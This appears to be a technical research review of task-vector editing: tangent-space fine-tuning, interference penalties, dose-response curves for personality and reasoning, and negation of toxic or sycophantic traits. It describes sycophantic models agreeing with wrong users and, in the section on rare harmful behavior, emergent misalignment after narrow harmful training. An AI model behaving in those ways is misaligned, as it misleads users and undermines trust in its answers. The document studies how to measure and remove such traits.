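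| α | Agrees with wrong users | Agrees with right users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 95% |
| −1 | 5% | 73% |
| −2 | 0.1% | 27% |

Subtracting the fine-tune once nearly eliminates the sycophancy but also makes the model contradict many users who are right. Subtracting it twice barely reduces sycophancy further and makes the model reject most correct claims. All the logits in this example are perfectly linear. Subtraction also exactly reverses side effects, so if the fine-tune made replies warmer, subtracting it makes them colder.

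Linearity also does not remove the damage that occurs in both directions. The negative log-probability of the correct token, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text, is convex in the logits, so it is also convex in α when the logits are linear in α. Its average at α and −α is therefore at least its value at zero. A step in one direction may improve predictions, but equal steps in both directions can't improve them on average.

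### Keeping the change away from other inputs

A tangent-space fine-tune can also change the model's output on inputs it wasn't trained on. For a linearized model trained from its starting weights, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues write the change in output on a new input x as a weighted sum over the training examples, Σᵢ βᵢ k(xᵢ, x), where k is the neural tangent kernel, which compares the two inputs' gradients. A fine-tune on flattering replies will therefore change the response to any prompt whose gradients resemble those of the training prompts, whether or not a person would see flattery in that prompt.

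Yoshida and colleagues turned this into something to minimize. Take two tasks, A and B. In the linearized model, adding τ_A changes the output on an input from task B by α_A τ_A·∇f(x_B; θ₀). Interference vanishes for every coefficient only if that product is zero, and likewise with the tasks exchanged. Their measure, τJp (for "τ-Jacobian product"), averages the squared size of the two products:

τJp = ½ ( ‖τ_A·∇f(x_B; θ₀)‖² + ‖τ_B·∇f(x_A; θ₀)‖² )

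Across the 28 pairs of the eight image tasks, pairs with a lower τJp lost less accuracy when the team added their vectors. The correlation was between −0.61 and −0.84, depending on model size. The team then added the unwanted product to the training loss as a penalty. For satellite images paired with aerial scenes, this cut τJp from 10.1 to 1.7. The penalty needs inputs from the protected task, but not their labels. To protect a chat model's other behavior, a developer could supply prompts on which its logits should not change. If those prompts also elicit the trait, though, the penalty would work against the fine-tune itself.

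Needing those inputs is a drawback when they are private or very numerous. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a summary. For a linearized model, the penalty equals τᵀGτ, where G is a matrix of products of gradients averaged over the protected data. Anyone who has G can compute the penalty without the data. The number of entries in G is the square of the number of weights, so the paper's method, TAK, approximates it layer by layer with pairs of much smaller matrices. Computing these for all eight image tasks took about four minutes, and the penalty added 12% to the memory needed for linearized training.

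Both penalties make accuracy insensitive to α when vectors are *added*. With TAK, eight combined vectors in ViT-B/32 scored 85.8% at α = 1 and 86.0% at the best α, whereas vectors from ordinary fine-tuning scored 32.0% and 73.5%. This is convenient for combining skills, but the model's logits still change with α. Accuracy stays flat because the top label no longer changes.

Subtraction has no comparable natural value of α. Yoshida and colleagues point out that without interference, the best α for forgetting would be infinitely large, since subtracting more would only reduce target accuracy. When some interference remains, theory gives no best value, so the engineer has to search for one.

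### Approaching linearity at lower cost

Several methods are designed to get some of these benefits without linearizing the whole network. *Parameter Efficient Multi-task Model Fusion with Partial Linearization* (2023) linearizes only the LoRA adapter, which adds little computation. Its task vectors overlapped less (were closer to orthogonal) than those from ordinary LoRA, although vectors from full fine-tuning sometimes overlapped even less.

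Linearizing the adapter also avoids the problem of two minus signs cancelling when both A and B are negated. Because B starts at zero, a small change to both matrices alters the weight matrix by ΔB·A₀ to first order, where A₀ is the starting value of A. Linearization drops the term ΔB·ΔA, which is quadratic in α. Reversing the adapter's change from its starting values therefore reverses the effect.

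*Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) trains only the four weight matrices in each attention module, without linearizing the network. The first-order approximation describes these modules better than the whole model. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) links disentanglement to orthogonality among weight vectors and adds a penalty, OrthoReg, that pushes the weight updates toward an orthogonal structure during fine-tuning.

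In DELTA, Sommariva and colleagues train a linearized teacher and an ordinary student side by side. The student learns both the task and how to reproduce the teacher's last hidden layer. At each step, they scale both task vectors by a random α between 0.5 and 1 and penalize any difference between the two models' activations in that layer. They also apply a penalty like TAK's to both models, computed on a large general dataset. Each training step takes three to four times as long as in ordinary fine-tuning and uses about twice the memory, but the finished student runs at normal speed.

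They compared most of these methods on negation, searching coefficients up to 2. Lower target accuracy and higher control accuracy are better.

| Training method | ViT-B/32 target | ViT-B/32 control | ViT-L/14 target | ViT-L/14 control | Runs as an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.4% | 63.3% | 65.0% | 75.5% | yes |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.4% | 60.5% | 18.1% | 72.3% | yes |
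| Attention modules only | 16.7% | 60.8% | 17.9% | 73.3% | yes |
| DELTA | 9.6% | 62.1% | 11.7% | 74.7% | yes |
| Tangent space | 9.3% | 60.5% | 7.1% | 72.1% | no |
| Tangent space with τJp penalty | 3.0% | 60.6% | 1.8% | 74.2% | no |
| Tangent space with TAK | 2.8% | 61.5% | 3.2% | 73.6% | no |

Attention-only training barely helps with the larger model. DELTA recovers much of the advantage of fine-tuning in the tangent space. DELTA's control accuracy on ViT-L/14 stayed well above the 95% floor of about 71.7%, so a coefficient beyond 2 might have removed more. The student matched its teacher only at positive coefficients, so its success at negation suggests the near-linear behavior extends to negative coefficients.

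The control scores probably make the methods with penalties look better than they are. ImageNet is the control task, and DELTA computes its penalty on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection from the same source. Porrello and colleagues likewise describe ImageNet as the data that a τJp-type penalty has to store for this test. These methods protect performance on the kind of image the test uses to measure damage, and performance on other images could have suffered more.

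The lowest target scores, 2% or 3%, are below the roughly 5% that untrained networks average by guessing on these eight tasks. This suggests that the models still have information about which answer is right. Such scores are expected in a linearized model, because fine-tuning raised the correct label's score relative to the others, and subtraction keeps lowering it as α grows. For sycophancy, the equivalent would be a model that recognizes the user's opinion and argues against it.

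### Tests on language-model behavior

Most of the evidence on tangent-space editing comes from image classifiers, but three papers from 2025 and 2026 include small tests of language model behavior.

Yoshida and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 model on highly toxic online comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. They scaled the vector by the largest coefficient that kept perplexity on Wikipedia text within 0.5 of its starting value. The original model produced toxic text in 1.3% of samples. Subtracting the vector from ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 1.1%, the vector from tangent-space training to 0.9%, and the vector from tangent-space training with the τJp penalty to 0.4%.

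The order matches the image results, but the first two differences are tiny, from 13 toxic outputs per thousand samples to 11 or 9. The penalized version did clearly better, but its perplexity rose from 29.4 to 29.9, the most allowed, while the other two reached only 29.7 and 29.6. Some of its advantage may come from this larger rise in perplexity.

*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Erdogan, 2026) provides something closer to a dose–response curve. Erdogan fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make the preferred reply in each pair more likely. One fine-tune favored helpful replies and another favored concise ones. He kept the helpfulness vector's coefficient α at 1 and raised the conciseness vector's coefficient from 0 to 5. A separate model then graded replies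 to 100 prompts for verbosity and helpfulness.

| α for conciseness | Verbosity, ordinary | Helpfulness, ordinary | Verbosity, tangent | Helpfulness, tangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5 | 51.3 | 55.1 | 51.8 |
| 1 | 50.1 | 50.9 | 59.7 | 56.6 |
| 1.5 | 46.9 | 50.1 | 57.3 | 57.1 |
| 2 | 24.4 | 39.2 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 33.3 | 37.1 | 51.7 |
| 4.5 | 10.0 | 32.9 | 24.3 | 46.6 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, verbosity and helpfulness barely change up to a coefficient of 1.5. Verbosity then falls by half in a single step, and helpfulness falls too. With tangent-space training, the decline is gradual. The two methods used different learning rates, so the same coefficient may not have the same strength in both, but they can be compared at equal verbosity. At a verbosity score of about 24, the tangent-space model scores 46.6 on helpfulness and the ordinary one scores 39.2.

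Even the tangent-space curve isn't straight, since verbosity seems to rise before it falls. The rise may not be real, because Erdogan's results include two different scores, 59.7 and 55.0, for the same tangent-space setting with both coefficients at 1. The later fall of more than 30 points is much larger than that discrepancy.

In the same sweep, Erdogan also measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to the concise reply in a pair. For the tangent-space model, this rose from 31% at α = 0 to 41% at α = 2.5, then hardly changed, although the replies it generated kept getting shorter. A pair counts as soon as the concise reply becomes more likely, so this measure levels off once few pairs remain to flip, whereas the grader's score reflects every further reduction in length.

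Sommariva and colleagues repeated this experiment with a student trained to imitate the linearized model. By the grader's scores, the student had nearly the same trade-offs between verbosity and helpfulness as the linearized model, and it took no more compute to run than an ordinary model. On the paired replies, it did slightly worse than the linearized model but better than ordinary fine-tuning. Neither Llama experiment used a negative coefficient, so only the GPT-2 test provides evidence about removing a trait.

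## How trait strength follows the coefficient

In ordinary networks, adding more of a trait fine-tune usually strengthens the trait, but equal steps in α rarely have equal effects. Most of the evidence concerns personality traits, which researchers have scored at many positive coefficients. They tend to summarize these scores as correlations. The scores at individual coefficients are more informative, because a correlation can hide bends and plateaus.

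### Ten personality vectors

In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten times, once toward the high end and once toward the low end of each Big Five personality trait (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Each fine-tune used supervised training on 10,000 dialogues. They then added each of the ten task vectors to the starting model at 20 coefficients from 0.1 to 2.0, which gave 200 models. Each model answered a 44-item personality questionnaire in the style of an interview, and a GPT model scored the replies from 1 to 5.

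The trait score and the coefficient α had a correlation above 0.9. Agreeableness ranged from 1.1 with the low vector to 4.9 with the high one, whereas a competing method that adjusts individual neurons covered only 3.0 to 4.2. Comparing the scores at α = 0 and α = 1 shows how much of the scale the first unit of α covers.

| Trait | Starting model | High vector, α = 1 | Room left above | Low vector, α = 1 | Room left below |
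|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 5.00 | 0 | 2.06 | 1.06 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 4.89 | 0.11 | 2.02 | 1.02 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 4.48 | 0.52 | 1.95 | 0.95 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.69 | 0.31 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 4.38 | 0.62 | 2.20 | 1.20 |

At α = 1, the low-agreeableness vector lowers the score by 2.91 points. Raising α to 2 can lower it by at most another 0.33, because the scale's minimum is 1. The high-openness vector already reaches the maximum score at α = 1. For eight of the ten vectors, the distance left to the end of the scale at α = 1 is smaller than the change so far, so their curves must flatten before α = 2. Only the low-extraversion and low-neuroticism vectors could keep changing the score at the same rate.

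A correlation above 0.9 can occur even if a trait score stops changing beyond full strength (α = 1). If a score rose in a straight line until α = 1 and then stayed flat until α = 2, it would correlate with α at 0.88 over the 20 coefficients that Sun and colleagues used. They plot each trait on a single axis, with the low vector's results to the left of zero and the high vector's to the right. On that joined axis, a curve that is flat beyond full strength on both sides would reach a correlation of 0.97.

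The replies kept changing after the questionnaire score had nearly reached the end of its scale. At α = 1, the low-agreeableness model wrote that it was only interested in people who could help it reach its goal. At α = 2, it wrote, "I'm a winner, and you're just a pawn in my game." The score had almost no room left to reflect this difference, so the flattening probably comes at least partly from the scale, as in the earlier example where a bounded rate hid a steady change in the logits. This doesn't show that the underlying change is linear.

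The effect can also start to flatten well below full strength. In an experiment by Ekin and colleagues with six modules that correct a model's internal signals, perplexity on code fell from 5.34 to 2.01 at half strength (α = 0.5) and to 1.71 at full strength, so half strength gave about 92% of the improvement. Perplexity on code isn't a trait, and the modules don't change any weights, but the result is a reason not to assume that α = 0.5 gives half the effect.

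A second worry is that these curves rely on models' self-descriptions. Sun and colleagues also counted linguistic features of the models' writing and found similar patterns, but the writing prompt asked each model to describe itself in 300 words. *Personality in weight space*, an unsigned 2026 project website about 134 trait adapters for the small model Qwen3.5-4B, compares self-description with behavior directly. In its tests, 100 of the adapters answered the same 44-item questionnaire, and a separate model scored their answers to ordinary prompts without being told which adapter wrote them. The correlation between the two scores was 0.40 for extraversion, 0.32 for conscientiousness, 0.04 for openness, and −0.15 for agreeableness, which is indistinguishable from zero.

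Their questionnaires differed from Sun and colleagues' interviews, so the weak agreement may not carry over. Still, a smooth curve for self-described agreeableness is poor evidence that a model's readiness to give in to a user also follows a smooth curve.

### Adapters trained on contrasting replies

Baines and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Cartography*, used a more elaborate recipe to train an amplifier and a suppressor for each of the same five traits. A suppressor is a separate adapter trained toward the low end of the trait and added with a positive coefficient, so it differs from a subtracted amplifier.

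Training begins with a short "constitution", first-person statements describing a character who is high (or low) on one trait and unremarkable on the other four. A larger teacher model, GLM-4.5-Air, then writes two replies to each prompt, one that fits the character and one that doesn't. The team trains a LoRA adapter on these pairs with direct preference optimization. Finally, the model generates reflections on its character and conversations with itself, and supervised fine-tuning on these transcripts reinforces the trait.

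Baines and colleagues mainly changed an existing pipeline by having the teacher write the rejected reply too. If the student model writes the rejected reply, the two replies differ in everything that distinguishes the teacher from the student, such as length, vocabulary and general quality, and the adapter learns those differences along with the trait. Having the teacher write both replies removes most of these differences. The team found that this gave cleaner directions with less correlation between traits, and that amplifiers and suppressors more reliably moved a trait in opposite directions.

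The tests covered six models from three families: Llama 3.1 at 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 at 8 and 32 billion, and Gemma 3 at 4, 12 and 27 billion. Each adapter moved its trait "largely monotonically" with α, meaning that more of the adapter nearly always gave more of the trait. This is a weaker claim than proportionality, since straight, S-shaped and stepped curves can all be monotonic. The evidence is also more limited for the Qwen and Gemma models. Only Llama was tested with the full sweeps, in which a model judged generated text. For the other five, the main measure of the trait was a multiple-choice personality test, which again relies on how a model describes itself.

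The judge's scale also limits the shape of these curves. It ran from −4 to 4, and unmodified Llama already scored about 2 on openness. An amplifier could therefore raise the score by only about 2 points, while a suppressor could lower it by about 6, so the amplifier's curve must flatten sooner even if both adapters change the model equally.

Adapters reduced from rank 64 to rank 1 still strongly affected the traits, so a very simple change to each weight matrix is apparently enough to shift them. The effect depends somewhat on the model that receives the adapter. Baines and colleagues interpolated between Llama's raw pre-trained version and its chat version, and the adapters still worked on a model only a quarter of the way to the chat version. Scores deteriorated on models closer to the raw version, possibly because such models struggle to answer multiple-choice questions at all.

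Individual replies can change less evenly than average scores as the coefficient α increases. In a side experiment, the team trained adapters for a model trained only on text from before 1930, and asked it how to resist returning to a distracting place or habit. With the conscientiousness suppressor at α = 1, the reply was still sensible advice about more pleasant surroundings. At α = 1.5, it was a first-person complaint about being disturbed, and at α = 2 it was only "by not going back." One prompt on an unusual model is weak evidence, but an average over many prompts would hide jumps like these.

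Traits also differ in how much they respond to a change in the weights. *Personality in weight space* used factor analysis to find five main directions among its adapters, then moved the starting model along each one. Moving the weights by the length of one typical adapter changed the most affected trait, on a scale from 1 to 7, by about 2.0 points for the competence direction, 1.8 for warmth and 1.6 for imagination, but only 1.0 for arousal and for fearful withdrawal. The fearful withdrawal direction moved all five measured traits by similar amounts. These figures are slopes of lines fitted over both positive and negative coefficients, so they allow comparison between traits but don't test whether any trait's response is linear. They suggest that a coefficient that works for one trait can't be reused for another.

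### Combining several vectors

A trait's score follows its coefficient less closely when five trait vectors are added to one model, which makes it harder to set the five levels independently. Sun and colleagues built 128 models, covering all 32 combinations of high and low for the five traits, with a shared coefficient of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. The correlation between a trait's coefficient and its score fell to an average of about 0.58, ranging from 0.42 for neuroticism to 0.69 for conscientiousness. Prompting for the traits, with words such as "very" or "a bit" to set the intensity, gave a higher correlation of 0.83.

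Sun and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the vectors, which they measured with cosine similarity. This measure is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Unrelated vectors with billions of entries normally have a similarity very close to 0. The ten personality vectors had similarities above 0.3, even though some of them push the same trait in opposite directions. All ten fine-tunes taught the model to chat in the style of the same dataset, so every vector includes that shared change.

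Even a similarity of 0.3 has a large effect when several vectors are added. Suppose five vectors have the same length and every pair has a similarity of 0.3. Then 30% of each vector's squared length lies in a part common to all five, and 70% in a part of its own. In the sum, the common parts reinforce one another while the individual parts point in different directions, so the common part makes up 68% of the sum's squared length. At α = 0.4, each trait's own part has 40% of its trained strength, but the common part has 200% because it is added five times. This fits another of their observations, that instruction-following got worse once the five coefficients added up to more than 2.0, which is why they stopped at 0.4.

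The drop in correlation from 0.9 to 0.58 is weak evidence of interference, because coefficients reached 2.0 for single vectors but only 0.4 for combinations. A narrower range lowers a correlation even if nothing else changes, since the same scatter in the scores is larger relative to the trend. If a straight line with random scatter gives a correlation of 0.9 for coefficients between −2.0 and 2.0, the same line and scatter give about 0.43 between −0.4 and 0.4. A fair comparison would scale single vectors over the narrower range too.

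Sparsifying the vectors first with DaRE (drop and rescale) raised the average correlation to about 0.65. DaRE sets a random half of each vector's entries to zero and doubles the rest. Two vectors that changed all the same weights then overlap on only about a quarter of them, and their cosine similarity falls by half on average. Sun and colleagues take the improvement as support for their explanation. Both measurements used the same range of α, so the improvement is better evidence than the drop in correlation. But doubling the surviving entries keeps the average change to each weight the same, including the part that all the vectors share. If the network responded linearly, this would make no difference on average, so it is unclear why sparsifying helps.

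Baines and colleagues had more success with combinations, which they describe as approximately additive. When they added a conscientiousness suppressor and an extraversion amplifier to Llama, both traits scored close to what each one's own adapter would have produced alone. The scores for the other three traits were harder to predict. Their training recipe may explain part of the difference. Each of their amplifiers has a negative cosine similarity with the matching suppressor, which is expected if contrasting replies by the same author removed much of the shared style.

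*Personality in weight space* reports less favorable results for mixtures. It tested ten mixtures of five directions, one for each Big Five trait, and compared the judged scores with the sum of the separate effects. The typical error was about half the size of the predicted effect and two and a half times the judge's noise. Effects added up reasonably well when the parts of a mixture pushed a trait the same way, but not when they pushed against each other. The model was half the size of the Llama model, and the directions weren't single trained adapters, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Still, opposing mixtures are the ones that matter to a developer who wants to cancel an unwanted side effect of one vector by adding another.

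### Thresholds between ordinary chat and explicit reasoning

Some behaviors seem to switch on at a particular coefficient. The most detailed example comes from *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which interpolates between two versions of Qwen3-4B, an "Instruct" model that answers directly and a "Thinking" model that first writes out a long chain of reasoning. With the Instruct model at α = 0 and the Thinking model at α = 1, the formula is the same as for scaling a task vector. The difference between the two models isn't strictly a task vector, though, because neither is known to be a fine-tune of the other.

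The Thinking model puts a special marker between its reasoning and its answer, and Wu and colleagues count a reply as explicit reasoning if it contains that marker. The first three measures in the table come from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The last is average accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

| α | Replies with the marker | Tokens per reply | Instructions followed | AIME accuracy |
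|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 1,174 | 83.5% | 46.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.0% | 4,933 | 79.7% | 52.2% |
| 0.4 | 1.6% | 6,492 | 70.2% | 55.8% |
| 0.5 | 69.9% | 2,932 | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| 0.6 | 99.6% | 1,445 | 85.9% | 71.0% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 1,556 | 86.9% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 100.0% | 2,091 | 86.6% | 80.4% |

The four measures respond differently as the coefficient increases. The marker goes from almost never appearing to almost always appearing between 0.4 and 0.6. Reply length rises more than fivefold, falls, then slowly rises again. Instruction-following dips in the middle of the range and then recovers. Mathematical accuracy climbs fairly steadily, fastest around the middle, and levels off by 0.8.

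Wu and colleagues divide the range of α into three stages and call the middle one a dramatic phase transition, but elsewhere they describe the marker's rise as smooth and gradual. Converting the rates to log-odds helps reconcile the two descriptions. On IFEval, the log-odds of the marker are about −4.1, 0.8 and 5.5 at α = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so the two steps are nearly equal, at about 5.0 and 4.7. The apparent jump therefore looks like a very steep S-curve measured at widely spaced points. Measurements at closer intervals on a larger model in the family, Qwen3-30B-A3B, support this reading. The marker appeared in 4.9% of that model's replies at α = 0.5, 34.2% at 0.55 and 74.3% at 0.6.

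The model also starts to reason at a lower α than the one at which it reliably produces the end-of-reasoning marker. One of the published replies at α = 0.4 opens with the Thinking model's characteristic musings about what the user wants and weighs each possible answer. It then emits a tool-calling marker instead of the end-of-reasoning marker, so it is counted as a reply without reasoning. The growth in reply length from α = 0.2 onward suggests that this was common. Unclosed reasoning may also explain part of the dip in instruction-following, since it would count as part of the answer and break any rule about length or format. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to limits on length. Between α = 0.4 and 0.6, the model's ability to mark where reasoning ends seems to change more than its ability to reason.

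Their experiments on parts of the network show that the marker and the quality of the reasoning can change separately. At α = 0.8, leaving the feed-forward layers at their Instruct values reduced the marker from 99.95% to 0.68%. Leaving the attention layers at their Instruct values kept the marker at 99.90% but lowered AIME accuracy from 80.5% to 71.5%. Interpolating only the middle third of the layers produced the marker in 11% of replies, and interpolating only the last third produced it in 31%, but interpolating both produced it in every reply. This could reflect a strong interaction between layers, but an S-curve would give the same result if each third added its own amount to the log-odds.

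The steep stretch varies with the model. It runs from about 0.4 to 0.6 in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.5 to 0.8 in the larger one, and 0.4 to 0.8 in a pair of Llama-based models. *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning efficiency, reports a similar location for the 4-billion-parameter pair, with stable reasoning starting at α = 0.6.

A measure that covers the whole text changes gradually with the coefficient rather than in a step. *MI-Distillation* (2026) interpolated between reasoning and instruct models, converted the resulting chains of reasoning into numerical representations of their content, and compared the distances between them. Neighboring coefficients produced similar texts, and the distance grew progressively toward the two ends. Sycophancy could similarly be measured by counting replies that reverse a correct answer, which could show a step, or by grading how much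 each reply defers to the user, which might show a gradual change.

### Thresholds for rare and harmful behavior

Emergent misalignment is a broad turn toward harmful behavior after training on narrow harmful data, such as risky financial advice. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that a sudden change inside the model accompanied its onset, a possible sign of a threshold. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports no reproducible transition of this kind. The models' internal representations drifted back and forth throughout training, whether a model was becoming more or less aligned.

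In the same experiments, a handful of well-behaved examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but this was mostly an artifact of their length, which differed from that of the earlier training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, the sudden recovery largely disappeared. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) likewise found that in most runs misalignment rose gradually as training loss fell.

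These experiments varied the amount and kind of training, which can change a task vector's direction as well as its length, so they give only indirect evidence about scaling a finished adapter. Scaling could produce an apparent threshold simply because the harmful behavior starts out extremely rare. Suppose its log-odds start at −7 and rise by 7 for each unit of α. The rate is then 0.1% at α = 0, 3% at 0.5, 50% at 1 and 97% at 1.5. A tester with 30 prompts would probably see at most one case at α = 0.5 and about 15 at α = 1, even though nothing in the network changed abruptly. Finding no cases of a rare trait at a small α is therefore poor evidence that a somewhat larger α is safe.

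### Scaling a finished adapter or stopping earlier

A developer who wants a trait at moderate strength could also stop training before the trait is fully developed, but this gives a different model than scaling does. Scaling moves along the straight line between the starting model and the finished one. Training follows a curved path, so an early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through) may lie well away from that line.

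In *Fusian*, Chen and Pan (2026) trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on Qwen3-14B for the eight poles of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people along four pairs of opposed traits, such as thinking and feeling. They saved the adapter after every training step and gave each saved copy a 50-item questionnaire. A trait's score is its share of the total points for both sides of its pair.

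The trait didn't build up evenly. In the "feeling" run, the score was 61% at step 3, 51% at step 6, about 96% by step 38, and 100% only by step 119. Some of the early instability may come from the scoring, which excludes neutral answers. A model that gave 48 neutral answers and two in character would score 100%.

Chen and Pan then set target intensities and measured how closely three methods matched them. The first method multiplied the finished vector by a manually chosen coefficient, following Sun and colleagues. The second used the saved checkpoint whose score was nearest the target. The third, their own method Fusian, selected ten stable checkpoints and trained a small network by reinforcement learning to choose a weighted average of them for each target.

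| Method | Average error, in percentage points | Correlation between target and result |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling the finished vector | 11.4 | 0.62 |
| Nearest saved checkpoint | 10.2 | 0.69 |
| Learned mixture of checkpoints | 6.8 | 0.88 |

Stopping training earlier isn't clearly better than scaling, because the small overall advantage of checkpoints depends heavily on one trait. For "intuition", scaling had a correlation of −0.15, so it gave no usable control, while checkpoints had 0.54. Scaling had the higher correlation for four of the eight poles (feeling, thinking, perceiving and judging). Without intuition, the average correlation was 0.73 for scaling and 0.71 for checkpoints, though checkpoints still had a slightly smaller average error.

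The nearest checkpoint's 10-point miss is also surprising, because Chen and Pan chose that checkpoint for its measured score. Either the available checkpoints had large gaps between their scores, or the same checkpoint scored differently when tested again. If it scored differently, much of the error for every method would be noise in the questionnaire and weak evidence about the shape of the curve.

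The learned mixture did much better, and Chen and Pan conclude that the relationship between weights and personality is too nonlinear for simple interpolation. In a test on the "feeling" trait, replacing the learned weights with a straight interpolation between the two nearest checkpoints doubled the error, from about 5 points to 10. However, they trained the mixing network on the same questionnaire that they used for the final comparison, so it could have learned the quirks of those 50 items. Neither scaling nor a saved checkpoint had that advantage. A fairer test of scaling would also let the user measure the dose–response curve first and read off the coefficient for each target. This works even if the curve isn't straight, as long as it rises steadily and the scores are reliable.

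Scaling and early stopping can be combined, since any checkpoint can be scaled. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* tested ten coefficients at several checkpoints of adapters trained on raw drilling reports. A coefficient below 1 consistently worked better than the full adapter. It raised the similarity between generated and reference answers by 3.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B, to 71.9%, and by 5.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, to 68.5%. Answer quality can peak at an intermediate α because more adaptation eventually does harm, whereas a trait score usually keeps rising. In practice, scaling is easier to adjust than early stopping, because a new coefficient takes one multiplication, while an intermediate checkpoint is available only if it was saved during training.

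## Does subtraction reverse the trait?

The dose–response curves above cover positive coefficients, which strengthen a trait. Removing sycophancy would take a negative coefficient, which subtracts the trait's vector. Subtracting a trait's vector usually lowers that trait's score. In one set of experiments, however, subtracting vectors for the opposite trait also lowered the score, when it should have raised it. Whether subtraction reverses a trait seems to depend largely on what the vector contains besides that trait.

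### Toxic comments and image tasks

Ilharco and colleagues introduced negation as a way to make a model forget. In their main language experiment, they trained GPT-2 Large on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8 out of 1, then subtracted the resulting vector from the starting model. They sampled 1,000 continuations of the prompt "I don't care if this is controversial", chosen to encourage toxic text, and used a classifier to count the toxic ones. As a control, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

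| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10 billion |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |

The random vector matched the toxic vector's length in every layer and changed neither measure, so the direction of the edit mattered, not just its size. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) reports similar evidence from robot-control models, where subtracting a vector cut success on its own task to 0%, while adding the same vector left success at 50%.

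Gradient ascent trains the model to make toxic comments less likely by increasing the usual loss on them. It eliminated toxic outputs only by destroying the model's ability to write coherent text. The classifier still gave the resulting gibberish an average toxicity score of 0.45, compared with 0.06 for the starting model's output, so its scores mean little for such text.

Training on toxic comments also teaches a model to write like an online commenter, and subtracting that style might reduce toxicity by itself. If this were the full explanation, training on non-toxic comments, which teaches the same style, should have made the model more toxic, but it lowered the toxicity rate to 1.8%. Style may still explain part of the effect, because the non-toxic comments also taught civility, which could have offset the style's effect on toxicity.

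Subtraction reduced toxic outputs from 48 in 1,000 to 8. The model already avoided toxic text 95% of the time, so subtraction only had to make it do so more consistently. Adding the vector raised the log-odds of toxic output by 3.3, while subtracting it lowered them by 1.8, though the vector may have been scaled differently in the two cases. Ilharco and colleagues tried strengths up to 1 in steps of 0.1 and reported the largest that kept perplexity within 0.5 of its starting value. The subtraction result was essentially at that limit.

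Subtraction reduced toxicity less in smaller models. The toxicity rate fell from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small. The drop in the small model is only 12 outputs in 1,000, which could be sampling noise, and a random vector lowered the rate to 3.2%.

The same paper tested negation on image tasks that the starting model could already do fairly well. In CLIP ViT-L/14, subtraction cut average accuracy on the eight target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector also lowered ImageNet accuracy to 72.9%, but it lowered target accuracy only to 60.9%. Gradient ascent lowered target accuracy to 3.9% and ImageNet accuracy to 16.3%.

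The drop in accuracy varied widely between tasks. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 76.4% to 2.7%, but accuracy on scenes such as churches and towers fell only from 68.3% to 50.8%. Ilharco and colleagues suspected that scenes were harder to forget because they resemble images in ImageNet, on which the edit had to preserve accuracy. Removing the overlapping ImageNet classes from the control test made little difference.

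They also found that subtraction tended to work better on tasks where fine-tuning had improved accuracy more. They suggest that a small improvement gives a less clear direction to reverse, which makes negation harder when a model already shows the unwanted behavior strongly. For such models, they recommend adding a vector from gradient ascent at partial strength. On CLIP, this gave a better trade-off between forgetting and damage than negation did, even though gradient ascent at full strength ruined the model. A chat model that usually gives in to its users would already show the unwanted behavior strongly, and the toxicity experiment provides little evidence about such a model.

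These results don't settle whether subtraction produces an *opposite* trait. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) counts subtraction as successful if the trait decreases, as do most experiments. The 2.7% accuracy on digits suggests a reversal, since guessing would give 10%. A toxicity rate can't show a reversal, because its lowest value means only that the text is harmless. A personality scale allows a better test because it runs from a trait to its opposite.

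### Ten subtractions, ten lower scores

Sun and colleagues tested whether subtracting a personality vector produces the opposite personality. They subtracted each of their ten vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at full strength (α = −1) and repeated the interview questionnaire, again scored from 1 to 5.

| Trait | Starting model | High vector added | High vector subtracted | Low vector added | Low vector subtracted |
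|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 5.00 | 2.28 | 2.06 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 4.89 | 2.76 | 2.02 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.35 | 1.95 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.69 | 2.60 | 1.33 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 4.38 | 1.30 | 2.20 | 1.75 |

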